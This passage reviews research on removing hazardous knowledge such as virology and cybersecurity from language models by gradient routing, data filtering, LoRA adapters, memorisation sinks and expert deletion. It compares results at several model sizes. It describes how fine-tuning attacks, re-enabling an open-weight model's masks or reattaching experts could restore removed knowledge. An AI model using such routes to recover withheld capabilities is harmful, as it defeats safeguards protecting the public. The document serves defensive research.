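With its Lisp module deleted, GRAM predicted Lisp only as well as the baseline had after 7% of its training. Deleting the cybersecurity module had less effect, leaving GRAM as good at predicting cybersecurity text as the baseline was after 76% of its training. GRAM's published scores imply a figure of about 0.69 for virology with the virology module off, assuming that the score for a forgotten subject hardly depends on which other module is on.

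Lisp therefore lowers GRAM's average in the virology column from 0.71 to 0.49, although it is the only one of the four subjects with no particular link to misuse. A filtered model trained on general text and virology also averaged 0.49 on the same three forgotten subjects. General papers, code and web pages apparently teach a model much of what it needs to predict cybersecurity papers, and neither method removes that knowledge.

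#### Which words become harder to predict

Roland and colleagues compared the loss on each token of a few sample sentences with the baseline's, because average loss does not show which words the model has become worse at predicting. In a sentence about herpes virus lying dormant in cells, deleting the virology module made "latency", "expression" and "viral" harder to predict, while the loss on function words hardly changed. In a sentence about nuclear fission, deleting the nuclear physics module raised the loss most on terms such as "fission" and "scission" (the point at which a nucleus splits). Switching the matching module back on returned these losses almost to baseline.

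However, the team chose these sentences to illustrate the effect. The same pattern also appears in the MaxEnt models, so a loss concentrated on technical terms cannot show whether knowledge was removed or suppressed. The fine-tuning test is more informative about this.

#### Turning a module partly on

A developer can also run a module at partial strength by multiplying its output by a number *t* between 0 and 1:

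MLP(*x*) = core(*x*) + *t* · module(*x*)

As the team raised *t* from 0 to 1, the score on the module's subject rose steadily from its level after deletion to about 1, while performance on general text stayed flat. Researchers already knew that LoRA adapters can be adjusted in this way, and the ones in this experiment behaved similarly.

Roland and colleagues suggest that such a dial could be useful where a deployment needs partial access to a subject. But the dial changes how well the model predicts the subject as a whole, and there is no reason to expect the harmless parts to return first. A developer who wanted to offer vaccine research without methods for making a virus more transmissible would need a separate module for each, and labels that distinguished the two.

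### How strong a rival LoRA is

LoRA matched GRAM in the main test and was slightly better at removal. It is also conceptually simpler, since the base model never trains on text labelled as part of a forgotten subject and the adapter is trained afterwards by a standard method. For an average subject, the adapter trained on about 40 million tokens of subject text plus a similar amount of general text, around 0.5% of the tokens used for the base.

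Earlier research gave reason to expect a worse result, because introducing a subject late in training can damage what a model already knows. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment also did little to test the adapters' limited capacity, because each adapter trained only briefly on a small dataset. They think the methods' results might differ if dual-use text made up more of the corpus or if the models trained on it repeatedly.

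The test of mixed updates at 200 million parameters also included LoRA. GRAM was better for the approved user, scoring 1.11 on retained subjects against LoRA's 0.90, but LoRA was better at withholding knowledge, scoring 0.61 on forgotten subjects against GRAM's 0.69. The team ran each method only once in this comparison.

Developers can adjust that trade-off in GRAM by changing the spread. The corresponding setting for LoRA is the ratio of general to specialist text. When the team varied this ratio in the story models, general performance rose from 0.82 to 0.90 and retained performance fell from 1.06 to 0.90, but performance on forgotten topics hardly changed.

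In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues call LoRA a strong baseline and say they cannot tell whether GRAM and LoRA are similar in general or only in this setting. They found two situations in which GRAM did clearly better, but caution that these are "two isolated experiments".

### Switching on all four modules

A security laboratory that also works on reactors might need modules for more than one subject. GRAM never had more than one module on during training in the 800-million-parameter experiment, so the team tested it with all four on.

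Virology scored 0.95 in this configuration and 0.98 when only its module was on, a difference within the measurement uncertainty. GRAM also did well on cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The score on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90, which is also within the uncertainty, though more runs might show that the drop is real.

Adding the outputs of all four LoRA adapters reduced performance much more, from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text. An approved user would gain access to more subjects but get a model that was worse at everything else. LoRA did about as well as GRAM only on Lisp, at 0.84.

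Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for GRAM's advantage. One possibility is that each adapter learns some of the same general corrections. Suppose the base model outputs 1.0 for a piece of general text and the right answer is 1.2. An adapter trained alone learns to add 0.2. If four adapters each learn this and the developer switches them all on, the output is 1.8. GRAM's modules may avoid some of this duplication because they train together with the core, which is also trained to predict general text with a random module on. The team has not tested either part of this explanation.

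The team tested six of the sixteen possible combinations: no modules, each module alone, and all four. Since all four worked well together, pairs and groups of three probably would too. With LoRA, a developer who knew which combinations users needed could train one adapter on each combination. This would take little compute compared with pretraining, but the team did not try it.

### Training with half of the labels missing

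In the main experiment, every document had a correct label. Real corpora are too large to label every document correctly, so Roland and colleagues ran another test, with 400-million-parameter models, in which they hid the labels of a random half of the training data, including general text. Filtering and LoRA treated all the unlabelled text as general text. In GRAM, the core and all four modules were active on unlabelled text and learned from it.

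The team had to resize GRAM's parts to get good performance. They shrank the core's MLP to 95% of the baseline's, and each module from about 10% of the baseline's MLP to 1.25%. They do not explain why smaller modules worked better. Every module now also trained on unlabelled general text, so larger ones might have learned more general knowledge, which deleting them would remove. But the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* warns that if a module is too small to hold the dangerous knowledge, the model will store some of it elsewhere.

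These are the scores with all modules or adapters removed:

| Method | General text | Forgotten subjects | Forgotten subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Filtering did badly because about 10 million tokens of unlabelled papers on each subject remained in its training data, and every weight in the model could learn from them. LoRA's base model had the same problem. GRAM trained on the same papers but scored far lower on those subjects after deletion. It was also 0.03 worse at general text, which is too little to account for the gap of 0.25 on the forgotten subjects.

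Roland and colleagues attribute the gap to absorption, in which a module that has learned from labelled papers leaves the core less to learn from unlabelled ones. The results fit this explanation, but the team did not measure what each part learned from the unlabelled papers.

Fine-tuning removed much of GRAM's advantage. Its score rose from 0.60 to 0.76 while filtering's did not change, so the gap shrank from 0.25 to 0.09. The paper's main text covers only the larger gap. Models this small recover a great deal from half a million tokens however good their labels are, so the missing labels were not the main cause of GRAM's weaker result after fine-tuning. In the scaling study, a fully labelled GRAM model of the same size rose from 0.52 to 0.72 when fine-tuned, although those figures leave out virology.

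#### Why random gaps are easier

Hiding half the labels gives the filter a recall of 50%, far below the 98% that Shilov and colleagues reported for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*. In their tests on Spanish, routing's advantage over filtering was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the forget data. GRAM's test falls inside that range, so a comparison at 98% recall would probably show a smaller difference.

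The choice of which labels to hide also matters. Suppose a corpus has 100 virology papers, of which 90 use standard terminology and 10 describe a hazardous technique in unusual terms. If a random half lose their labels, the module should still learn from about 45 standard papers and 5 unusual ones, which gives it a reasonable chance of recognising the unlabelled papers of both types.

If a real classifier instead missed all 10 unusual papers and caught everything else, its recall would be 90%, but the module would have no labelled example of the technique. The module would then predict those 10 papers less well, leaving more error for the core to learn from. A developer could therefore have much better recall than in GRAM's test and still leave the most dangerous technique in the core. Filtering would also fail on those papers, and GRAM would probably do somewhat better because the module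 could help with their more ordinary passages. The size of that advantage is unknown, and Roland and colleagues list label errors that depend on the data as a question for future research.

The test also included missing labels but no incorrect ones. If a classifier marked many harmless biology papers as virology, their contents would go to the module, and deleting the module would remove useful knowledge.

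### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes to see how the methods behave at different scales. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The general text grew from 0.96 billion tokens for the smallest model to 99.4 billion for the largest, and the text on each of the four subjects stayed at about 0.25% of that amount.

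The study covered one profile, in which the model kept virology and lost the other three subjects. The scores for forgotten subjects come from the project page by Roland and colleagues. The last column is derived from the amounts of text they report.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning text as a share of the subject's training text |
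|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 22% |
| 100M | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 200M | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 5% |
| 400M | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 2.6% |
| 800M | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.3% |
| 2B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 5B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

The scores fall steadily with size, and the team concludes that capability removal improves with scale. The decline is as large for filtering as for GRAM, so it does not come from the modules, and Roland and colleagues suggest that it comes from the baseline. A small model spends most of its training learning ordinary language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger one also learns the details of cybersecurity or nuclear physics, so a model trained without the relevant papers falls further behind it.

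GRAM became a closer substitute for filtering as the tested models grew. At 50 million parameters, it scored 0.04 higher than filtering on forgotten subjects, and from 800 million onwards the difference was below 0.01. General performance also stayed close, at 0.96 for GRAM and 0.98 for filtering in the largest models. However, LoRA removed slightly more at every size.

The forgotten scores in these runs average cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Virology was the subject kept, although Roland and colleagues' July 2026 summary describes the widening gap as a gap on virology. At 800 million parameters, the GRAM average of 0.49 is the mean of 0.76, 0.65 and 0.07. A fall of about 0.63 in the Lisp score alone could account for the whole decline in GRAM's average between 50 and 800 million parameters. Lisp cannot account for most of the later decline, because its score could fall by only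 another 0.07. By 5 billion parameters, cybersecurity and nuclear physics must have averaged about 0.63 or less, compared with 0.71 at 800 million.

#### A fixed attack on a growing model

The scores after fine-tuning fall even faster, from 1.09 to 0.45 for GRAM. Anthropic says that bypassing the protection became relatively more difficult and expensive as the models grew, but the attack always used the same half million tokens. That was more than a fifth of the baseline's text on the subject for the smallest models and a five-hundredth for the largest. At the smallest size, fine-tuning lifted even the filtered model above the baseline.

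Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this decline is expected when the amount of text is fixed. An attacker who could collect half a million tokens for a small model could collect as many for a large one, so using a fixed amount is a sensible way to test an attack by someone with few resources. We can learn little from it about an attacker with a research library, who could use many more papers. To find out whether larger models resist fine-tuning better, the team would also have to increase the amount of attack text along with the training data, or measure how much text each model needs to match its baseline.

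#### The largest runs

The team trained the 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter models only once for each method, so there is no estimate of how much their scores would vary between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall decline, because all three methods show it and the scores for forgotten subjects varied little between runs at 800 million parameters. But between the two largest sizes, the scores changed by only about 0.01 for each method, which is too little to show whether the decline continues or has begun to level off.

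At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored 1.51 on virology with the module on, well above filtering at 1.01 and LoRA at 1.05. This happened because the unadjusted sampling factor gave the GRAM model more virology data than the team intended. The team also reports its guess at the correct score, which is close to those of the other methods. The extra data did not visibly weaken removal, since GRAM still matched filtering on the forgotten subjects, but the largest GRAM model was not trained with the settings a developer would choose.

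#### Better at the subject without the module

Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms, even when their compute ratios are lower. Each ratio compares a model with a baseline of the same size, and larger baselines perform better.

At 5 billion parameters, an average compute ratio of 0.42 corresponds to the baseline after about 42 billion tokens of training. The 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens in total. The 5-billion-parameter model with its cybersecurity module deleted therefore probably predicts cybersecurity papers better than the 800-million-parameter model does with its module on. If a fixed level of knowledge is enough to help an attacker, a large enough model could reach that level without the module, even if the compute ratio kept falling as models grew.

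## Modules assigned by source instead of by hazard

With SGTM and GRAM, a developer has to decide before training which subjects are hazardous and label text accordingly. If another hazard is discovered later, the model has no module for that subject that can be deleted. Other designs assign neurons by the source of each text, whether or not the text is harmful, so the developer can decide after training what to remove.

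Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) developed the first of these designs, *Memorization Sinks*, with the different aim of stopping models from reciting text that appears many times in their training data, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. They began by testing strict gradient masking and concluded that it was the wrong approach.

### The case against strict masking

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model of about 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 stories that appeared 128 times. Following Cloud and colleagues' 2024 method, they divided the neurons in each MLP into a general group and a memorisation group. The repeated stories could update only the memorisation group, and the other stories could update only the general group. Both groups were active on every story during training.

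The masked model was worse than an ordinary one at predicting unseen stories, even before any neurons were deleted. Deleting the memorisation group made it worse still, and the harm from deletion grew as training went on.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the first result to lost training signal. A model can still learn grammar and storytelling from a story that appears 128 times, but masking keeps the general neurons from learning from it. The loss was unusually large in this experiment because the repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 story presentations, or about 39% of the training data. In GRAM's main experiment, all four dual-use subjects together amounted to 1% of the general text. The repeated stories were also the same kind of text as the rest, whereas much of what a model learns from a virology paper is knowledge the developer wants to keep out of the core.

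They explain the second result by co-adaptation, in which the general neurons come to depend on neurons that the developer later removes. Suppose the right output for an ordinary story is 1 and the memorisation neurons contribute 0.3. Training on ordinary stories cannot change those neurons, so it adjusts the general neurons to supply the remaining 0.7. Deleting the memorisation neurons then lowers the output to 0.7, even though the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories.

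Ghosal and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified linear network that sees the memorised example once and then trains on other examples for *N* steps. They compare the network after deletion with one that never saw the example, and show that for an input *x* the two outputs differ by at least

*N* · *η* · (1 − *η*)^*N* · *c*² · ‖*x*‖

where *η* is the learning rate and *c* is the smallest similarity between any two training inputs. Their summary of the theorem says that the gap grows in proportion to *N*. The full formula guarantees this only for a while, because the factor (1 − *η*)^*N* shrinks. With a learning rate of 0.01, the guaranteed gap peaks after about 100 steps and is close to zero after 1,000. The real gap could still be large at that point, but the measured losses are better evidence than the theorem that the dependence keeps growing.

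#### How the later methods respond

SGTM counters co-adaptation by setting the module to zero on labelled retain data, and GRAM by training the core alone on most general batches. Ghosal and colleagues used neither precaution in their test, nor the short repair training that Cloud and colleagues used after deletion. Roland and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained GRAM without the core-only batches.

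The loss of training signal is harder to avoid. SGTM discards the signal by design, and GRAM's spread recovers part of it but also lets part of the subject into the core. So the objection applies to the 2024 method, but only half of it applies to SGTM and GRAM.

### A set of neurons for each text

Ghosal and colleagues propose an alternative, MemSinks, that uses a pool of extra neurons called memorisation sinks. Each text has an identifier that determines which sinks are active while the model trains on it, so the same sinks are active whenever the text reappears. The shared neurons are active on every text and learn from all of them, because MemSinks doesn't mask their gradients. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

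In the main experiment, each MLP had 4,096 neurons, of which 70% were shared and 30% (about 1,230) were sinks. Each story activated 30% of the sinks, or about 370.

The shared neurons can memorise a story too, so the method relies on them forgetting it. Suppose each step trains on one story, and a given story comes up every 40 steps. Between two appearances, the shared neurons undergo 39 updates from other stories, which partly overwrite its details. A given sink is active for only about 12 of those updates, so it keeps more of what it learned. Once the sinks predict the story well, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it. Grammar still builds up in the shared neurons because every story reinforces it.

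Deleting the sinks left the model about as good at predicting unseen stories as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories, near zero in the ordinary model, rose to roughly two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, deletion closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. A substantial part of the memorised text therefore remained in the shared neurons. Removing this much may be enough to make recitation less likely, but a developer trying to remove a dangerous protocol would want much less to remain.

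The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it isolated the stories much less well when 50% did.

### NULLs: many masks from one pool

MemSinks deletes the whole pool at once, so a developer cannot use it to remove one source and keep the others. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted the design to make this possible in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, and called the result NULLs. It has a shared backbone, which corresponds to the core, and a pool of sinks. The developer divides the training data into sources, which can be articles, publishers or groups of documents on similar topics. Each source's identifier seeds a pseudo-random number generator, which picks that source's sinks. The same identifier always produces the same selection, called a mask, so the developer doesn't have to store the mask.

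Suppose the pool has six sink neurons and each source uses two. There are 15 possible pairs, so up to 15 sources can have different masks. Source A might get sinks 1 and 2, source B sinks 2 and 5, and source C sinks 3 and 6. A then shares sink 2 with B and no sinks with C. Of the 14 pairs other than A's, 8 share one sink with it and 6 share none.

In the Wikipedia experiment, each layer had 500 backbone neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. Each article used 100 of the sinks, which allows about 10²³² different masks. Two randomly chosen masks share 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average, so any given article interferes with few of another's sinks. Giving each of the roughly 6 million articles its own 100 sinks would require 600 million sinks per layer.

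Because the pool is so much smaller than that, each sink serves about 75,000 articles. Ghosal and colleagues describe removing a source either by never switching on its mask again or by permanently setting its sinks to zero. The second method also affects other sources that share those sinks. In the small example, zeroing sinks 1 and 2 to remove source A would also destroy half of B's sinks. At full scale, removing one article this way would take only a sink or two from most other articles, but removing 55 articles would zero about half the pool.

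All the tests used the first method, which leaves the weights unchanged. That can work for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls the masks. It would not protect an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights and the mask-generating code could enter the removed article's identifier and switch its sinks back on.

### Removing one Wikipedia article

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model for seven passes over Wikipedia, about 32 billion tokens in all, treating each article as a separate source. To test the model's knowledge, they had GPT-5 turn factual sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions, each with several plausible wrong answers. They then calculated a truth ratio, which is the probability the model gave the correct answer divided by the average probability it gave the wrong ones, adjusted for length. They counted a fact as known when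 this ratio was above 1.

To simulate deletion, they replaced the article's mask with the mask of the most similar other article. They then compared 200 randomly chosen facts that appeared in only one article with 200 randomly chosen facts that appeared in several. The truth ratio for most of the single-article facts fell to nearly zero, while the results for shared facts hardly changed.

Some facts that appeared in only one article survived. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues compared NULLs with a model retrained without the target articles. The retrained model could also answer questions about these facts, presumably by inferring the answers from other articles. NULLs closely matched the retrained model on facts that could be inferred, facts that could not, and facts shared between articles. Two post-hoc unlearning methods did much worse, reducing knowledge of related articles roughly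 as fast as knowledge of the target.

The separation had little effect on overall performance. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks and an ordinary transformer of the same size averaged 55.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Both models were weak, however, and scored only a few points above chance on one benchmark with two options per question.

This is close to ideal for a copyright claim, because the article's own contribution disappears and common knowledge stays. The same property is a drawback for a dual-use subject, because a dangerous technique described in ten virology papers is shared knowledge, and removing any one paper would leave it in the model. To remove the technique, the developer would have to group all ten papers as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues list requests that do not match a predefined source as an open problem.

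### Removing a topic, and trying to restore it

The second experiment used broader sources and is closer to the dual-use case. Ghosal and colleagues sorted web text into 5,000 groups by meaning and added the seven Harry Potter books as one more group. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the whole set of 3.8 billion tokens, and a comparison model of the same size on the web text alone.

When the books' mask was replaced with that of the nearest other group, the NULLs model matched the comparison model in its loss on the books' text and on 200 questions about them. Given the opening words of the first book, it continued with a coherent passage about a city council. With the books' own mask, it mentioned Hogwarts and several characters, but its sentences made little sense.

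They also tried to bring the knowledge back, a test they did not run on the Wikipedia model. They fine-tuned the NULLs model and the comparison model, which had never seen the books, on part of the books and measured their loss on the rest. The two models relearned at about the same rate, while an ordinary model treated with a post-hoc unlearning method recovered within 10 steps. Prompts optimised by computer to extract passages from the books worked no better on the NULLs model than on the comparison model.

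This is good evidence that sinks can hold a whole topic, even though the backbone trained on every page of the books. But Harry Potter is an unusually easy topic to isolate. Its characters and places are invented, most of the detailed information about them comes from seven books, and the developer knew which texts those were. Virology is spread over thousands of papers and draws on ordinary biology and chemistry. Sorting text by meaning might put those papers into several groups, and the backbone would then learn whatever the groups had in common.

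### Whether the shared weights need shielding

The main difference between NULLs and GRAM is which texts update the shared weights. NULLs updates its backbone on every text, while GRAM freezes its core on some of the dual-use batches. Roland and colleagues call this difference "simple but potentially important" and say it is meant to isolate the removable subjects better, but they do not claim to have shown that it isolates them better than NULLs does.

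Ghosal and colleagues argue that gradient routing needs separate neurons for each source, and that it isolates sources so completely that training on one cannot help the model learn from another. The need for separate neurons is a real limitation for anyone who wants to control millions of articles, since GRAM's largest test had 20 topics. The claim about isolation is too strong, since all general text trains the same core in both SGTM and GRAM.

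NULLs was not tested against a gradient-routing baseline, and GRAM's comparisons do not include NULLs. The NULLs experiments measured recall of individual facts and of one set of novels, while the GRAM experiments measured loss on a few broad subjects at seven model sizes.

The closest available test is GRAM's experiment on children's stories with a spread of 1, which is similar to how NULLs would work if a topic were treated as a single source. In that experiment, the core retained much more knowledge of the removed topics than when the developer froze the core on some batches. SGTM's looser variants also separated biology less well than its strict version.

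These results favour shielding, but they may not carry over to NULLs. Each story topic supplied 5% of GRAM's training text, so the core had little time to forget it between examples. A subject that made up 0.25% of the text would leave much longer gaps. On the other hand, virology papers repeat and reinforce one another, and the theory behind NULLs predicts that knowledge reinforced across many texts will be stored in the backbone when those texts belong to different sources. If all of virology is a single source, it is unclear what the theory predicts, and only an experiment testing both methods on the same corpus could resolve the question.

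### EMO: experts that specialise by document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), a mixture of experts developed at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Berkeley, learns its own groupings without source identifiers. Experts in an ordinary mixture tend to specialise in things like prepositions or proper names. EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that often appear in the same pools come to specialise in related subjects.

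To choose the pool, the program averages the router's probabilities over the whole document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one. For a document of two tokens, the router gives these probabilities:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
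| Second token | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 3. The first token goes to expert 1, as it would have anyway. The second would have gone to expert 4 but has to go to expert 3.

The full model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, and eight of them process each token: one that is always on and seven that the router picks. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 1 trillion tokens and varied the size of the pool at random from document to document so that it would work with different numbers of experts. It performed almost as well as an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data, scoring slightly lower on most of the tests.

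The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to one field, such as physics or law, and tested the model on questions from that field. EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with a quarter of the experts and about 3 points with an eighth, while the ordinary model's fell by about 10 and 15 points. A user who needs only one field could therefore run EMO with far less memory.

Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could also use these groups to withhold risky biomedical knowledge, but they have not tested this. Their experiments measure how well the model performs in one field after a developer removes the experts for everything else. To test whether hazardous knowledge is gone, the developer would instead have to remove the biology experts and then ask biology questions. A model could do well on the first test and still fail the second, because even if 32 experts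 are enough to answer biology questions, the other 96 might also contain a good deal of knowledge about biology.

EMO's training gives some reason to expect this. The pool ranged from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose from, so an average document could use about half of them. The always-on expert and the attention heads also learned from every document.

The closest thing to a removal test used a miscellaneous category of questions from no single field. On these questions, small subsets of EMO's experts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that different groups of experts hold different abilities. The result suggests that leaving experts out removes some abilities, but they did not measure which subjects were lost or whether fine-tuning would restore them.

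## Routing in a model that has already been trained

SGTM, GRAM and NULLs all require the developer to decide how to group the training data before pretraining starts. Many developers already have a trained model and can't afford to retrain it. Cloud and colleagues could not get their 2024 procedure to work on such a model. In October 2026, two teams reported versions of routing that start from a trained model. One tries to move hazardous knowledge the model already has, and the other tries to isolate an unwanted behavior the model learns in later training.

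### Why masking alone should fail

A gradient mask controls which weights learn from new data, but it does not remove what the weights have already learned. Suppose neuron 1 in the two-neuron network has already learned to output 2 for a forget example whose target is 2. The developer adds neuron 2, which starts with an output of 0, and lets only neuron 2 learn from forget data. The error is already zero, so training does not change neuron 2, and deleting it leaves the network's output at 2.

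Absorption works against the developer when the model has already been trained. The core has already learned the subject, so little error remains to train the module. Roland and colleagues note that filtering, and adapters trained on a filtered base, avoid this problem because the shared weights never learn the subject. To move knowledge out of the core of a finished model, the developer has to copy it into the module and also make the core forget it.

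### REX: copying experts and making the originals forget

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, attempts both with a method called REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts). The team applied REX to three open-weight mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The forget data were the WMDP document collections on biology or cybersecurity, and the retain data came from FineWeb-Edu.

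REX first adds eight experts to every layer, which already has 128 or 256. Each new expert is a copy of an existing one with a little random noise added. To choose which experts to copy, REX measures how often the router picks each one on forget data and subtracts how often it does so on retain data. An expert with rates of 9% and 8% is probably useful in general, while one with rates of 5% and 1% is more specific to the hazardous subject.

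The program then scales the originals down to 30–70% of their strength. At full strength they would compete with the copies for hazardous text, but setting them to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

#### Three mechanisms

The model then trains on both kinds of data, with its attention heads and other shared weights frozen. Gradient masking follows the same rule as in SGTM. Forget data can update only the added experts, and retain data can update only the original ones. Both kinds of data can update the router.

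**Activation masking** keeps the added experts out of the forward pass on retain data. Suppose the router picks the two highest-scoring experts for each token, and three original experts score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 while an added expert scores 1.8. The router would normally pick the original expert with 2.0 and the added expert. REX sets the added expert's score to minus infinity, so the router picks the original experts with 2.0 and 1.5. This way, the original experts learn to handle general text without the added ones. Nothing in this training reinforces the original experts' hazardous knowledge, and the team expects it to fade.

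**Routing losses** train the router to separate the two kinds of text without the mask, which is absent once training ends. One loss concerns the weight that the router gives to the added experts. In the example, the added expert would get about 45% of the weight. On forget data, the loss pushes the average up to at least 75% (65% for Gemma), and on retain data it pushes the average down to 2%. The other loss applies only to retain data and keeps the added experts from being picked at all:

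rank loss = max(0, *δ* − (*s* − *h*))

Here *h* is the highest score of any added expert, *s* is the lowest score at which an original expert would still be picked, and *δ* is a margin of 0.1. In the example, the loss is 0.1 − (1.5 − 1.8) = 0.4, and it reaches zero once the added expert's score falls to 1.4.

In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the team set the learning rate of the added experts to zero, so they remained frozen copies and the hazardous text trained only the router. In those runs, REX copied existing knowledge, sent hazardous text to the copies, and relied on the originals to forget. SGTM instead routes new learning into a module.

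### How much the deletion removes

The team tested the mechanisms separately on Intern-S2 with biology as the forget subject. The original model scored 83.4% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 25%. The table's pre-deletion scores are derived from the drops the team reports.

| Training | WMDP-Bio before deletion | WMDP-Bio after deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 79.4% | 64.3% | 15.1 |
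| No activation masking | 80.7% | 65.9% | 14.8 |
| No routing losses | 84.0% | 70.2% | 13.8 |
| Gradient masking only | 84.2% | 68.4% | 15.8 |

With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% after the team deleted the added experts. This variant still started with copied experts and weakened originals, so masking would probably remove less from an unprepared model.

The full method ended about four points lower than the masking-only variant because it had already lost about five points before deletion. Deleting the experts lowered the full method's score by 15.1 points and the masking-only variant's by 15.8. The extra mechanisms therefore seem to have made the whole model forget some biology without moving more of it into the added experts. The team ran each variant once, so gaps of a point or two may be chance.

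As a control, the team deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts. The score averaged 78.9% over five attempts, almost unchanged from 79.4%, so the choice of experts matters. The added experts hold some of the model's ability in biology, but most of it is elsewhere in the model.

### The cleanup after deletion

The team attributes the remainder to incomplete forgetting in the original experts and to the weights that REX never trains, such as the attention heads. To address it, they apply RMU, a post-hoc unlearning method, to expert networks in three early layers. They also apply RMU in the same way to the original models, so readers can see what each step contributes.

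| Model and subject | Original | Experts deleted | RMU alone | Experts deleted, then RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 41.6% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 30.9% | 29.4% |

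The low scores in the last column come mostly from the RMU cleanup. On Intern-S2, REX's training and the deletion together lowered the biology score by 19 points, and RMU lowered it by another 35. RMU alone would have lowered it to 33.3%, less than four points above the full method. The earlier steps mattered more on Gemma, where RMU alone left the biology score 15 points higher than the full method did.

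Reattaching the added experts to the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raises its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which is the team's best evidence that the knowledge sits in those experts. But deleting the same experts before the cleanup lowered the score by only 19 points. Much of the 48-point recovery probably occurs because the experts give hazardous text a path around the layers that RMU disrupted, which lets the model use knowledge stored elsewhere.

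#### Effects on general benchmarks

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the cleaned models scored 4.0 to 5.6 points below the originals when the subject removed was biology, and 0.9 to 2.4 points below when it was cybersecurity. The team's headline figure for Qwen3.5 is a change of less than 3 points, but this is the difference between the model with and without its added experts, when both versions have already had all the other processing. Compared with the original model, the loss was 5.2 points. In the cybersecurity run, Gemma also lost 18 points on a test of mathematical word problems, though later fine-tuning restored most of that.

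Much of the damage in the biology runs was to harmless neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects dropped from 86.9% to 66.9%, compared with a drop from 81.7% to 79.0% on the rest. In Intern-S2, the full method lowered scores on these neighbouring subjects by about 20 points, while RMU alone hardly affected them. The team takes this as a sign that deletion removes knowledge whereas RMU only suppresses answers, but the loss is still considerable for a medical student using the public model.

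### Fine-tuning with and without the added experts

The team then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science material. For REX, they reattached the added experts, fine-tuned the complete model, and deleted the experts again. The router is meant to keep sending hazardous text to the added experts, so that deleting them also removes whatever the model relearns. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned the cleaned model without reattaching the experts.

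| Model and subject | Original | RMU alone | REX, fine-tuned without the experts | REX, fine-tuned with the experts, then deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 84.0% | 78.8% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 84.5% | 81.0% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.8% | 71.5% | 55.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 55.3% | 43.5% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 59.1% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 29.8% |
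| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 51.1% | 37.6% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

In all six cases, REX with its own procedure scored lower than every usable baseline among the nine unlearning methods that the team had tuned separately. The complete model also stayed useful to approved users, scoring within 2.3 to 6.0 points of an original model given the same fine-tuning.

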